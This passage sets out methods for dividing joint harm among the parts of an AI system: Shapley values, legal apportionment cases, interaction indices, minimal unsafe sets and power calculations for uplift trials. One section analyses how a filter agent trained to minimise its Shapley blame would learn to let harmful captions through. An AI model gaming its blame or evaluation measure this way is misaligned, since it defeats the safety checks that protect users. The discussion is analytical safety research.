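The invented case shows why these conditions allow only one division. Its 58 points consist of 3 that appear whenever the image is present, 8 that appear whenever the caption is present, and 47 that appear only with both. The caption is a null player for the 3 points, so the image gets all of them. The image is a null player for the 8, so the caption gets all of those. The two parts are symmetric with respect to the 47, so each gets 23.5. By additivity, the image's share is 3 + 23.5 = 26.5 and the caption's is 8 + 23.5 = 31.5.

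The argument works for any number of parts because every harm table breaks down into pieces of this kind, which the economist John Harsanyi called dividends. Harsanyi showed in 1959 that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of the group that produces it, as Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*.

Additivity is the hardest of the four conditions to justify. Ferey and Dehez defend it with a case in which firms A and B pollute one fish farm and firms B and C pollute another. Under an additive rule, each firm pays the same total whether the court settles the two claims together or separately. An evaluator who scores harassment and self-harm separately gets the same consistency only if the overall score is the sum of the two. If the overall score is the higher of the two, a caption's shares of the two category scores need not add up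 to its share of the overall score.

People who dislike additivity can derive the Shapley value without it. In a companion paper, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez use a result by the economist Peyton Young. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two conditions with monotonicity, which means that a part's share cannot fall when the harm it adds to each combination stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is again the only rule that meets all the conditions.

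### Different patterns with the same shares

In the pure AND case, a part adds 0 if it comes first and 100 if it comes last. In the pure OR case, these amounts are reversed, so each part's share is 50 in both cases. Yet deleting one part removes all the harm in the AND case and none of it in the OR case, so a platform couldn't predict from the shares alone how much harm filtering out one part would prevent.

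Unequal shares can be just as ambiguous. In the salmon pond from the previous section, the firm that pours in 50 units takes the total past the lethal 75 in every order except the two in which it comes first. Its share is therefore 4/6, and the other two firms get 1/6 each. Ferey and Dehez also describe a railway bridge that collapses once the load reaches 16 units. A train weighs 10, and three people have left weights of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. The heaviest weight causes the collapse in every order except the two in which it comes last, so the shares are again 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. But removing the largest polluter would save the fish, while the bridge would still collapse without the heaviest weight.

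Shares also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the output. Suppose a harm requires both the image and the caption, so each gets ½. If the caption has two sentences and both are necessary, the evaluator could instead treat the output as three parts with ⅓ each. The caption's share then rises from ½ to ⅔, though the output is the same. With nine necessary sentences, it would be 9/10.

The effect is smaller when the original components also do some harm separately, as in the invented case. Suppose each of the caption's two sentences is harmless without the other. The image and the two sentences then split the 47 points equally, and the sentences split the caption's own 8 points. The image's share falls from 26.5 to 18.7, and the text's rises from 31.5 to 39.3.

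Splitting the text into sentences can also lower its share. If a hateful picture is enough by itself to cause the harm, and the caption is equally hateful but only when both its sentences are present, the case has the same structure as the bridge example. The text's share then drops from ½ to ⅓. Adding a sentence that never affects the harm does not change the shares, because that sentence is a null player.

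If money or blame depends on the shares, the maker of the image has a reason to count each sentence of the caption as a separate part, and the maker of the caption has a reason to do the same with the objects in the image. Evaluators can limit this by deciding what the parts are before measuring. A sensible rule is to make each part something that a person could filter, retrain or supply separately.

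### Combining causation with fault

The Shapley value divides the 47 points of interaction equally, even if one company behaved much worse than the other. A weighted Shapley value divides them in proportion to weights that somebody chooses. If w is the image's weight and 1 − w is the caption's, the shares are

image: 3 + 47w

caption: 8 + 47(1 − w).

Suppose a court decides that the caption's maker ignored warnings and deserves a weight of 80%. The caption's share is then 45.6 and the image's is 12.4, which still sum to 58.

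Ferey and Dehez find this logic in *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001. Mrs Webb, a bank employee whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, fell in the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It held the trust 75% responsible for the amputation and the bank 25%, because the bank's negligence had brought her to the doctors.

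| | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| The fall | £53,945 | £0 |
| The amputation | £28,002 | £84,006 |
| Total | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Total with equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 |

These are weighted Shapley values with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. They also follow the third Restatement's two steps, causation first and then responsibility.

The match with *Webb* is weaker evidence than it seems, because any percentages the judges chose for the amputation would have given a weighted Shapley value. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and find that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. Weighted values keep each party's payment between the harm it would have caused alone and the harm it added to what the others did. For the image, these limits are 3 and 50. In a pure AND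 case they are 0 and 100, so causation doesn't rule out any division of the harm, and the division depends entirely on the weights.

Weights give odd results when either cause alone is enough. For two fires that each cause a loss of 100, the dividends are 100 for each fire and −100 for the pair, which avoids counting the loss twice. A party with a weight of 75% receives 75% of that reduction and pays only 100 − 75 = 25, so giving a careless party more weight reduces its bill. No payment can satisfy the limits here, because they require each party to pay at least 100 and at most 0. With equal weights, the Shapley value still assigns 50 to each party.

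Ferey and Dehez mainly study harm that grows in steps, as in *Webb*. If three parties in a chain add damage of 10, 20 and 30, their unweighted shares are 30, 20 and 10. The last party adds the most damage but has the smallest share, because its damage would not have happened without the other two. If the same rule were applied to AI agents that pass work along a chain, an agent that made an early mistake would be assigned part of the blame for everything that followed. A developer might reasonably want weights that reflect how easily each later agent could have caught the mistake.

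Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, apply the Shapley value to companies that fixed prices together. They compare the results with simpler rules proposed by legal practitioners, which divide damages by sales, by profits or equally per company, and find that these rules mostly conflict with the Shapley shares. Dividing an AI system's harm in proportion to each supplier's revenue would probably conflict with them too.

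### Incentives, and blame among agents

Shapley shares can deter carelessness where but-for liability fails. In the river case from the previous section, each firm's but-for liability was 30, too little to make it spend 49 on prevention. The Shapley value averages the 70 fish that a firm kills alone with the 30 it adds when the other firm also pollutes. Each firm's share is therefore 50, which makes prevention slightly cheaper than liability. Lando and Schweizer find that the Shapley value gives injurers the right incentives in general, essentially because the victim receives full compensation.

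*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) is less favourable to the Shapley value. It studies agents that work together on a series of decisions, and measures how far the team's result fell short of the best it could have achieved. A group's contribution is the improvement it could have made by switching to its best behaviour while the other agents carried on as before. The Shapley value meets the paper's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and no blame for agents who make no difference, as well as Young's monotonicity. It fails performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent's blame not rise when the agent does better and the others' behaviour stays the same.

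An invented example shows how this can happen. One model writes captions and another filters them. If the filter passes everything, the system loses 60 points for harmful captions and none for harmless ones. If the filter blocks everything, the system loses 50 points for the lost posts, whether or not the captions are harmful. The writer produces harmful captions. The table shows the blame assigned to the writer, then to the filter, under four of the rules that Triantafyllou and colleagues compare.

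| Rule | Filter passes everything (cost 60) | Filter blocks everything (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 55 and 5 | 25 and 25 |
| But-for contribution | 60 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 60 in total, split not fixed | 0 and 0 |
| Average participation | 30 and 13.3 | 8.3 and 8.3 |

Blocking harmful captions lowers the cost from 60 to 50 but raises the filter's Shapley share from 5 to 25. When the filter passes everything, the writer could have solved the whole problem alone, so most of the blame falls on the writer. When the filter blocks everything, better captions would help only if the filter changed too, so the two share the blame equally. A filter trained to minimise its share while the writer stayed the same would learn to let harmful captions through.

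Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same failure in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves, with a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent performed best when it had an accurate model of its partner, but its Shapley blame was lowest when that model was wrong.

This doesn't contradict Lando and Schweizer's result. They ask whether parties who all respond to their expected bills will end up taking care, while performance monotonicity assumes everyone else's behaviour is fixed. Retraining one model at a time is closer to the second case.

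Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition, so each alternative lacks at least one of these properties. But-for contributions reward better performance but don't sum to the total. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than the improvement that group could have made by itself. It often leaves most of the harm unassigned and can treat identical agents differently.

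Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation, which takes each group's possible improvement, divides it equally among the members who matter, and averages over all groups. In the invented case, it lowers the filter's blame from 13.3 to 8.3 when the filter does better. However, it accounts for only 43.3 of the 60 points before that change and 16.7 of the 50 after it. It also guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when a change in one agent's behaviour doesn't alter which agents matter.

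The Banzhaf index is another close relative of the Shapley value. It gives every set of other parts the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, instead of averaging over orders. With two parts the results are identical, but with more parts the total is no longer reliable:

| Case | Shapley values | Sum | Banzhaf values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts, all needed | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¾ |
| Three people and a car, any two enough | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | ½, ½, ½ | 1½ |
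| Three firms and a pond | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | 1 | ¾, ¼, ¼ | 1¼ |

The Banzhaf index also fails performance monotonicity, so an evaluator who switches to it loses the correct total without fixing the incentive.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider evaluators who are unsure how the agents behave. In their simulations, using a best guess of that behavior typically over-blamed an agent. To avoid this, a more cautious method gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, but it leaves more of the harm unassigned as the uncertainty grows. An evaluator with a noisy harm table must similarly choose between a full set of shares that may be unfair and a more cautious set that may explain little of the harm.

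### Hundreds of actions as parts

An output with two parts needs four measurements, but one with 20 parts needs over a million. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) deal with far larger cases in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulate an economy, a stock market and a social network, with language models playing the people. They ask which actions were responsible when inflation becomes unstable, the market turns volatile or opinions polarise beyond a threshold set by experts.

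Each agent's action at each time step counts as a separate player. The economy has 10 agents and runs for about 34 steps on average, so there are roughly 340 players. To remove an action, Tang and colleagues replace it with a safe action chosen by experts and rerun the simulation with all the other actions as recorded, so the other agents can't react to the change. The scores therefore resemble the direct effect of an image when its original caption stays in place, and they may misjudge what would have happened if the agents had been free to respond.

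Trying every subset of 340 actions is impossible, so Tang and colleagues draw 1,000 random orders. For each order, they start with only safe actions, restore the real ones one at a time and record how the risk changes after each. For the simulated economy, this takes about 340,000 runs per event.

They checked the sampling on small versions of the economy and the market, with 4 agents and 5 steps. The resulting 20 actions have 1,048,576 subsets, few enough to compute exact values. With 1,000 orders, the average cosine similarity between the sampled and exact scores was at least 0.991 for every model, where 1 means identical proportions. With 10 orders, it fell as low as 0.66. This is good evidence that 1,000 orders work well for the small versions, but it is less clear how well they work for 340 actions, because each action's share is much smaller and random error could more easily hide it.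 Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest scores, so it can be high even if the ranking of minor actions is wrong.

Tang and colleagues then replaced the 3 or 10 highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. Across three simulations and five models, the Shapley scores produced the largest fall in 24 of 30 comparisons. A but-for measure, which replaces one action at a time, did best in the other six, five of which replaced only three actions. This is expected, because the but-for measure would do best by definition if only one action were replaced. Two other methods, which asked a language model to score the actions, often did no better than random scores. In the market simulation, the three-action results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku are identical for all five methods, which looks like a copying error, so the count of 24 may be slightly off.

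The results depend heavily on the safe actions, and Tang and colleagues report no test with different ones. The safe action is to work and spend at a rate of 80% in the economy, to hold in the market, and to do nothing in the social network. A trader who holds throughout therefore gets a score of zero, even if buying would have steadied the price. If the safe action were a modest purchase, the same trader could receive a large share of the blame. Replacing the highest-scoring actions can't reveal a poor choice of safe actions, because that test uses the same ones.

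Because Shapley values sum to the total, Tang and colleagues can add them up by agent, by time or by type of behaviour. They conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They measure concentration with a Gini coefficient, which averages between 0.33 and 0.61 across the simulations and models. The coefficient would be 0.5 if half the agents were equally responsible and the other half had no effect, so "a small subset" seems a little strong. Each agent's total also depends on how the evaluator divides that agent's behaviour into actions. If an event needs one action by one agent and two by another, the second agent gets ⅔ of the blame, as a caption does when its two sentences count separately.

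### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Shapley values are best known in AI from SHAP, a framework for explaining how each input affects a model's prediction. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in business statistics, mentions two debates about such explanations, both of which matter for joint harm. One concerns inputs that depend on each other, and the other concerns the difference between attribution and causation.

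Parts that depend on each other may rarely occur apart. If a model always writes its captions to fit an image, a caption beside a blank is an artificial case, yet it enters one of the two orders averaged for each part. With many parts, most of the combinations in the formula may be artificial. Their harm can still be worth knowing, since a filter that deletes images would create some of them. But a decision to turn off image generation calls for the image's total effect.

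A related complaint is that the calculation includes orders that never happened. If the model drew the image first, using only that order would give the image 3 points and the caption 55, which also sum to 58. Dehez describes a family of values that assign different probabilities to the orders, and the Shapley value is the one that treats all orders as equally likely. The argument for equal probabilities is that the order of production is a poor guide to responsibility. If shares depended on that order, a company could reduce its share from 50 points to 3 by delivering its image before the caption.

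Symmetry is also open to question. Ferey and Dehez quote Young's warning that it looks harmless but requires a judgment about what should count as equal. For example, two companies can contribute identically to every entry in a harm table even though only one of them knew about the danger. The standard reply is to use weights, which allow unequal treatment, but someone still has to justify them.

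The objection about causation is the most serious for safety work, because no single intervention changes the harm by a component's Shapley value. The caption's share of 31.5 matches neither the effect of deleting it nor the effect of publishing it without the image. Defenders can reply that the Shapley value is meant to divide a total, not to predict the effect of an intervention. A developer can therefore use the shares of 26.5 and 31.5 to divide a fixed penalty between two models, but not to decide which part to filter.

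## Treating the combination itself as the unit of harm

In the invented case, 47 of the 58 points of harm appear only when the image and the caption are together. An evaluator can report this and decline to divide them. The report would list 3 points for the image, 8 for the caption and

60 − 5 − 10 + 2 = 47

for the pair. The Shapley value would instead hand half of the 47 to each part.

Keeping the 47 separate lets a reader rebuild the whole harm table from these three numbers and the background harm of 2. For example, the image's but-for contribution is 3 + 47 = 50, which a reader can't work out from the Shapley shares of 26.5 and 31.5. The interaction also distinguishes the pure AND case (+100) from the pure OR case (−100), which have the same Shapley shares.

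A separate entry for the pair still needs a named baseline. The interaction is 47 points with a blank baseline but only 4 with the free substitute caption, so a report of "47 points of joint harm" is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

### Three or more parts

Three parts form three pairs and one trio, and each of these groups can have an interaction of its own. Harsanyi's dividends, which the Shapley value divides equally among the members of each group, can also be reported undivided. A group's dividend is the harm left over after subtracting everything that its smaller subgroups account for:

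a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of the group S, including the empty set and S itself. For a pair, this is the interaction.

Suppose the three pictures of an overdose score 60 together and 0 in any smaller combination. The trio's dividend is then 60 and all the others are 0, which describes the harm exactly. But the number of dividends grows quickly, from 7 for three parts to 1,023 for ten.

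Interaction indices shorten the list by covering only groups up to a chosen size, such as single parts and pairs. They must still account for the harm from larger groups, and they differ in how they divide it among the groups they cover.

The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of the three main indices. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) traces its pairwise form to Guillermo Owen in 1972 and its general form to Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens in 1999. To score two of the pictures, an evaluator treats them as a single item, puts that item and the third picture in a random order, and calculates the pair's interaction given what came before it. The interaction is 60 if the third picture came first and 0 otherwise, so the average is 30. The scores for the three pairs therefore total 90, which is more than the harm.

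Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted scores that sum to the total, so their Shapley-Taylor index averages each pair's credit over all possible orders of the three pictures. A pair is credited with 60 only when the third picture comes before both of its members. That happens in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 20 and the three pairs total 60. Single pictures get only their standalone contributions, which are 0 here.

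*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) scores parts and pairs so that their sums come as close as possible to the measured harm of every combination and match it exactly for the whole. For the overdose, this gives 30 to each pair and −10 to each picture.

The table compares the indices on the overdose pictures and on the Restatement's parked car, which rolls away if any two of three people lean on it. The car's harm is also set at 60.

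| Measure | Overdose: each picture | Overdose: each pair | Car: each person | Car: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Faith-Shap | −10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 0 (trio: 60) | 0 | 60 (trio: −120) |

The Shapley-Taylor scores are the same in both cases, although the overdose needs all three pictures and the car needs only two people. The other two indices give each pair of people at the car an interaction of 0, even though nobody can move the car alone. Two people need each other when the third is absent, but either one is enough when the third is present, so the positive and negative interactions cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zero a defect.

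Tsai and colleagues respond with an example where the Shapley-Taylor index does badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. The natural score for a pair is about −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. The whole team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 units. The Shapley-Taylor index spreads this total over the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1 and cooperation looks helpful.

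First principles alone don't determine which interaction index to use. Tsai and colleagues explain that the conditions that single out the Shapley value for individual parts don't single out one index for interactions, so each index needs an additional condition. The Shapley interaction index also drops the requirement that scores sum to the total. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), which presents a method for estimating these scores, notes that even within one index, scores can depend on the largest group allowed. Under Faith-Shap, for example, an overdose picture scores 20 if the evaluator allows only single parts, −10 if pairs are allowed, and 0 if the trio is allowed too.

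For an image and a caption, the choice of index matters little, because all three give the pair 47. With three or four parts, an evaluator can report all 7 or 15 dividends instead of choosing an index, and readers can calculate the index they prefer from those. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) gives the formulas for the Shapley value and the first two indices.

### Adding or multiplying

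Suppose the harm is 2 with neither part, 4 with only the first, 10 with only the second and 20 with both. If effects add, the first part adds 2 to the baseline and the second adds 8, so we would expect a harm of 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 with both. The actual harm is 20, so the interaction is +8. If effects multiply, the first part doubles the harm and the second makes it five times as large, so we would expect 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. This equals the actual harm, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

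Asbestos and smoking are a real example of this. They interact strongly on the additive scale, where the interaction accounts for 432 of the 602 deaths per 100,000 man-years among men with both exposures. On the multiplicative scale, the interaction is mildly negative, because 602 is slightly below the expected rate of about 648 (58 for asbestos alone × 123 for smoking alone / 11 for neither). Someone who reads only that asbestos and smoking "do not interact" could badly underestimate how many deaths a campaign against either would prevent.

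For deaths, the additive scale is the better guide to prevention, because each death counts the same. A grader's scores from 0 to 100 have no such unit, so the step from 5 to 10 may not be as bad as the step from 55 to 60. In the invented case, the interaction remains on a multiplicative scale, which predicts 2 × 2.5 × 5 = 25 against an actual 60. But a grader who ranked the four combinations in the same order and scored them 2, 5, 10 and 13 would find no interaction on the additive scale.

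If an image alone scores the same as no output, but adding it to a caption raises the harm score, then the interaction between them is positive on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. Pure AND cases, in which neither part is harmful alone, meet this condition. When each part is slightly harmful alone, the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale, so evaluators should say which one they used.

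*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) examines a model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue slides and RNA data. The model adds up a score and then takes its exponential to get a risk. The study measured interaction in the score rather than the risk, because two inputs that only add in the score would multiply in the risk and so appear to interact.

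### Interaction inside a model

The glioma study is part of a line of research on whether models that take several kinds of input really combine them. *MM-SHAP* (2022) measures how much a model relies on text and how much on images, as percentages that sum to 100. For ALBEF, a vision-language model, the text percentage on one benchmark averaged 62.4% in a version tuned to answer questions about pictures and 56.0% in a version tuned to match phrases to objects. These percentages can't show whether text and image interact, because a 50–50 split could come from a model that scores the picture and the words separately and adds the results, or from one whose output depends only on the combination.

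InterSHAP was designed to separate the two. *MSCR* (2026) defines its global version as the share of a model's output behaviour that comes from interactions between types of input. The corresponding share of the harm in the invented case is 47/58, or 81%. Published figures for models can be far lower. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) introduced a training objective meant to make models combine their inputs more. The objective raised the share from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC, a set of hospital records. The paper calls this strong evidence of richer interaction. The increase is clear, but over 90% of the models' behaviour still came from the inputs separately. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a model has little to combine if one input usually gives the answer.

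*MultiSHAP* (2025) works at a finer level, scoring each pairing of an image patch with a word in the text. It also shows whether the patch and the word reinforce or suppress each other. Applied to a moderation model, it could show whether the model connects the edge of the rooftop with the word "falling".

All these methods measure influence on a prediction, not harm in the world. If a moderation model gives the rooftop picture, the sentence and the pair the same low score, the interaction in its predictions is zero, but the pair is still dangerous. A model's predictions can also show a strong interaction for a harmless combination. MM-SHAP doesn't take accuracy into account, so it still produced percentages for a version of ALBEF that rejected every correct caption in the test.

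Harm also depends on facts outside the model's input. If a substitute for the caption is freely available, the interaction in the harm nearly disappears, but the moderation model's response to the original image and caption stays the same. InterSHAP can help explain why a detector misses joint harm, but it can't supply the values in the harm table.

### Minimal unsafe sets

An evaluator who has only "safe" and "unsafe" labels can list the minimal unsafe sets, which are the combinations that are unsafe but become safe when any one member is removed. Making an output safe by deleting parts requires removing at least one member of every minimal unsafe set.

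| Case | Minimal unsafe sets | Fewest removals that make it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Image and caption, cutoff of 30 | The pair | Either part |
| Same slogan in picture and caption | The picture; the caption | Both parts |
| Three overdose pictures | All three together | Any one picture |
| Three people and a car | Each of the three pairs | Any two people |
| Three firms and a salmon pond | The largest polluter with either of the others | The largest polluter |

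This list separates cases that the Shapley value and some of the indices fail to distinguish, and it can be used directly to choose a safeguard. But like the labels, it depends on where the evaluator sets the cutoff.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes such sets for AI agents. The parts are capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together make another one available. For example, a price and a visa check together allow an agent to book a flight. A set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never makes a forbidden capability available.

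Spera's central theorem, from March 2026, is that two safe sets of capabilities can become unsafe when joined. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but the two agents together can reach f. This has the same structure as the AND fire. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is "intentionally minimal" and that the phenomenon is not a new mathematical observation. Logicians already knew of it, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless permissions. Spera claims originality for formalizing it for AI agents and concluding that checking components one at a time can't guarantee a safe system.

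The theorem doesn't show how often dangerous combinations arise. Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that required several things at once. These were ordinary dependencies, mostly like those in booking a flight, so the figure shows that the AND pattern is common but doesn't measure how often it leads to harm.

The framework also implies that every subset of a safe set is safe, because adding a capability never removes a danger. This doesn't always hold for images, captions and comments. In Hateful Memes, a new picture can make an offensive caption harmless. In the tax example, the old function led to 2 errors with its comment and 10 without it, so under a cutoff of 5 it would be safe only with its comment. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a safe output stays safe when part of it is deleted.

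Finding all the minimal unsafe sets can take a very long time because there can be so many of them. Suppose a harm requires ten ingredients, and either of two interchangeable parts can supply each one. There are only 20 parts but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets, and each further ingredient doubles the number. Spera appears to be mistaken in stating that it is also hard to decide whether one given set is minimal (the theorem calls the problem coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method unlikely). Spera's own algorithm quickly works out everything that a set of capabilities can lead to, so it is enough to run it on the whole set and then once with each member removed in turn.

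A regulator cannot determine exactly which pairs of agents are safe by approving agents individually, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Their proof uses numbered senders and receivers. Each sender transmits its number, and each receiver does something dangerous only if it gets a message with its own number. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the approved list. But the list would then approve sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair.

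The same argument applies to captions that are harmful only beside particular images. It shows that no list of banned components can block every harmful pair while allowing every harmless one. A cautious regulator could still ban every receiver, which would block all the harmful pairs but also the harmless ones.

### Whole systems, and who changes what

System safety engineers go further and treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, their organisation and the conditions of use. On this view, an image with its caption would still be too small a unit, since the harm also depends on who sees the post and what the platform does about it.

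*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with a history of disasters. Accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Evidence that a component is safe in one system can also mislead people about its safety in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

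Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that an AI model can't be safe in isolation, and criticises the *International AI Safety Report* for treating safety largely as the reliability of models. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. An unreliable weather model can be part of a safe flight, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

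An obvious objection is that changing "the system" always means changing something in particular. If a platform decides that no post may score above 30, it can delete the caption, delete the image, block the pair or add a human reviewer. The 47 points of interaction are no reason to choose one of these over another. Dobbe partly agrees with the objection, since he wants engineers to start from safety requirements for the whole system and translate them into requirements for components and their interactions.

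That translation doesn't require dividing the 47 points. The platform needs to know how much harm each change would prevent and how many harmless posts it would block. Deleting the caption leaves 5 points of harm and deleting the image leaves 10. If the image also appears in a thousand harmless posts and the caption in only twenty, blocking the caption prevents more harm and affects fewer harmless posts, so it is the better choice whatever share of the blame the caption's author deserves.

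A harder problem is that nobody may take responsibility for harm assigned only to a combination. The suppliers of the image and the caption can each say that their part passed its tests. Kroll and colleagues list the way complexity spreads accountability thinly as one cause of past failures. They also warn against blaming only the nearest person, such as the safety driver charged after an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018.

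They prefer organisations that share responsibility for safety widely but make clear who decides. They also want records that connect a system's behaviour to the decisions behind it. For the rooftop post, this would mean naming someone with the authority to block combinations, and recording which images the caption's developers expected it to accompany. Neither step requires assigning a percentage to each part, though a court that has to divide damages between two suppliers would still need to do so.

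## Uplift studies when several components contribute

Researchers use uplift studies to find out how many people could follow a set of instructions, which they can't learn by reading the instructions. Uplift is the change in what people can do when they gain access to an AI system. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised trial in which two groups attempt the same task. The control group uses existing tools such as web search, and the treatment group uses the same tools plus the AI. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, a difference too large to be luck almost certainly comes from access to the AI.

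That difference measures the effect of the whole package. In an invented and harmless example, people have an hour to fold a difficult origami figure, and an AI system gives the treatment group written steps and a diagram. If 5% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The trial can't show whether the steps, the diagram or the combination made the difference. At least four patterns fit the result:

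| Pattern | Neither | Steps only | Diagram only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the combination | 5% | 8% | 7% | 20% | 10 |
| The steps do everything | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0 |
| The effects add | 5% | 12% | 13% | 20% | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | −15 |

If the task were dangerous and the developer stopped the model from drawing diagrams, the success rate would fall to 8% under the first pattern and 12% under the third. It would stay at 20% under the other two.

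Real trials often test even larger packages. The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave the treatment group models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, so its result can't be attributed to any one company's model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 recommendations from May 2026, warns against bundling AI with other advantages, such as a better interface or extra training. Hong and colleagues avoided the training problem by giving all participants the same four-hour course in using AI before assigning them to groups.

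### Four groups instead of two

A factorial design randomises each component separately, so every combination has its own group. The origami trial would need four groups, all with web search. One would get nothing else, one would get the steps, one the diagram, and one both.

The four success rates form a table like the harm table, and we can calculate all the earlier measures from it. If the first pattern holds, the steps have a standalone contribution of 8 − 5 = 3 points and a but-for contribution of 20 − 7 = 13 points. The diagram's contributions are 2 and 12 points, respectively. The interaction is 20 − 8 − 7 + 5 = 10 points, two-thirds of the total uplift.

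The Shapley values are 8 points for the steps and 7 for the diagram. Experimenters already calculate these values as "main effects". A component's main effect is the average of its effects with and without the other component, which equals its Shapley value when there are only two components. Reporting only main effects or Shapley values therefore hides the difference between the AND and OR patterns.

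The experimenter also has to decide whether participants can work around a missing part. If people chat freely with a model that can't draw, some will ask it to describe the diagram in words, and the trial will measure the total effect of removing diagrams. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter has to prepare the steps and the diagram in advance and use the same ones throughout the trial.

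Each further component doubles the number of groups.

### The cost of detecting an interaction

Researchers commonly recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) with a test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no effect (5% significance). For a difference between success rates, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / d²,

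where d is the effect to detect and the sum runs over the success rate p of every group involved. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term p(1 − p) measures how much chance affects each group's result.

For the total uplift of 15 points, the calculation involves two groups:

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.15² = 7.85 × 0.2075 / 0.0225 ≈ 72.4.

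That means 73 people per group, or 146 in all. For the interaction of 10 points, it involves four:

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736 + 0.0651 + 0.1600) / 0.10² = 7.85 × 0.3462 / 0.01 ≈ 271.8.

That means 272 people per group, or 1,088 in all, about seven and a half times as many. The smaller effect multiplies the number per group by 2.25, and the chance variation in two extra groups multiplies it by about 1.67. Doubling the number of groups then doubles the total.

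Even with 1,088 people, the estimate of the interaction would be rough, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. An evaluator who kept 73 people per group and added two more groups would have only about a 31% chance of detecting the interaction.

Some of the other measures cost much less:

| What the trial should detect | Size in points | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
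| Total uplift | 15 | 73 | 2 | 146 |
| But-for contribution of the steps | 13 | 105 | 2 | 210 |
| But-for contribution of the diagram | 12 | 128 | 2 | 256 |
| Shapley value of the steps | 8 | 107 | 4 | 428 |
| Shapley value of the diagram | 7 | 139 | 4 | 556 |
| Interaction | 10 | 272 | 4 | 1,088 |
| Standalone contribution of the steps | 3 | 1,057 | 2 | 2,114 |
| Standalone contribution of the diagram | 2 | 2,210 | 2 | 4,420 |

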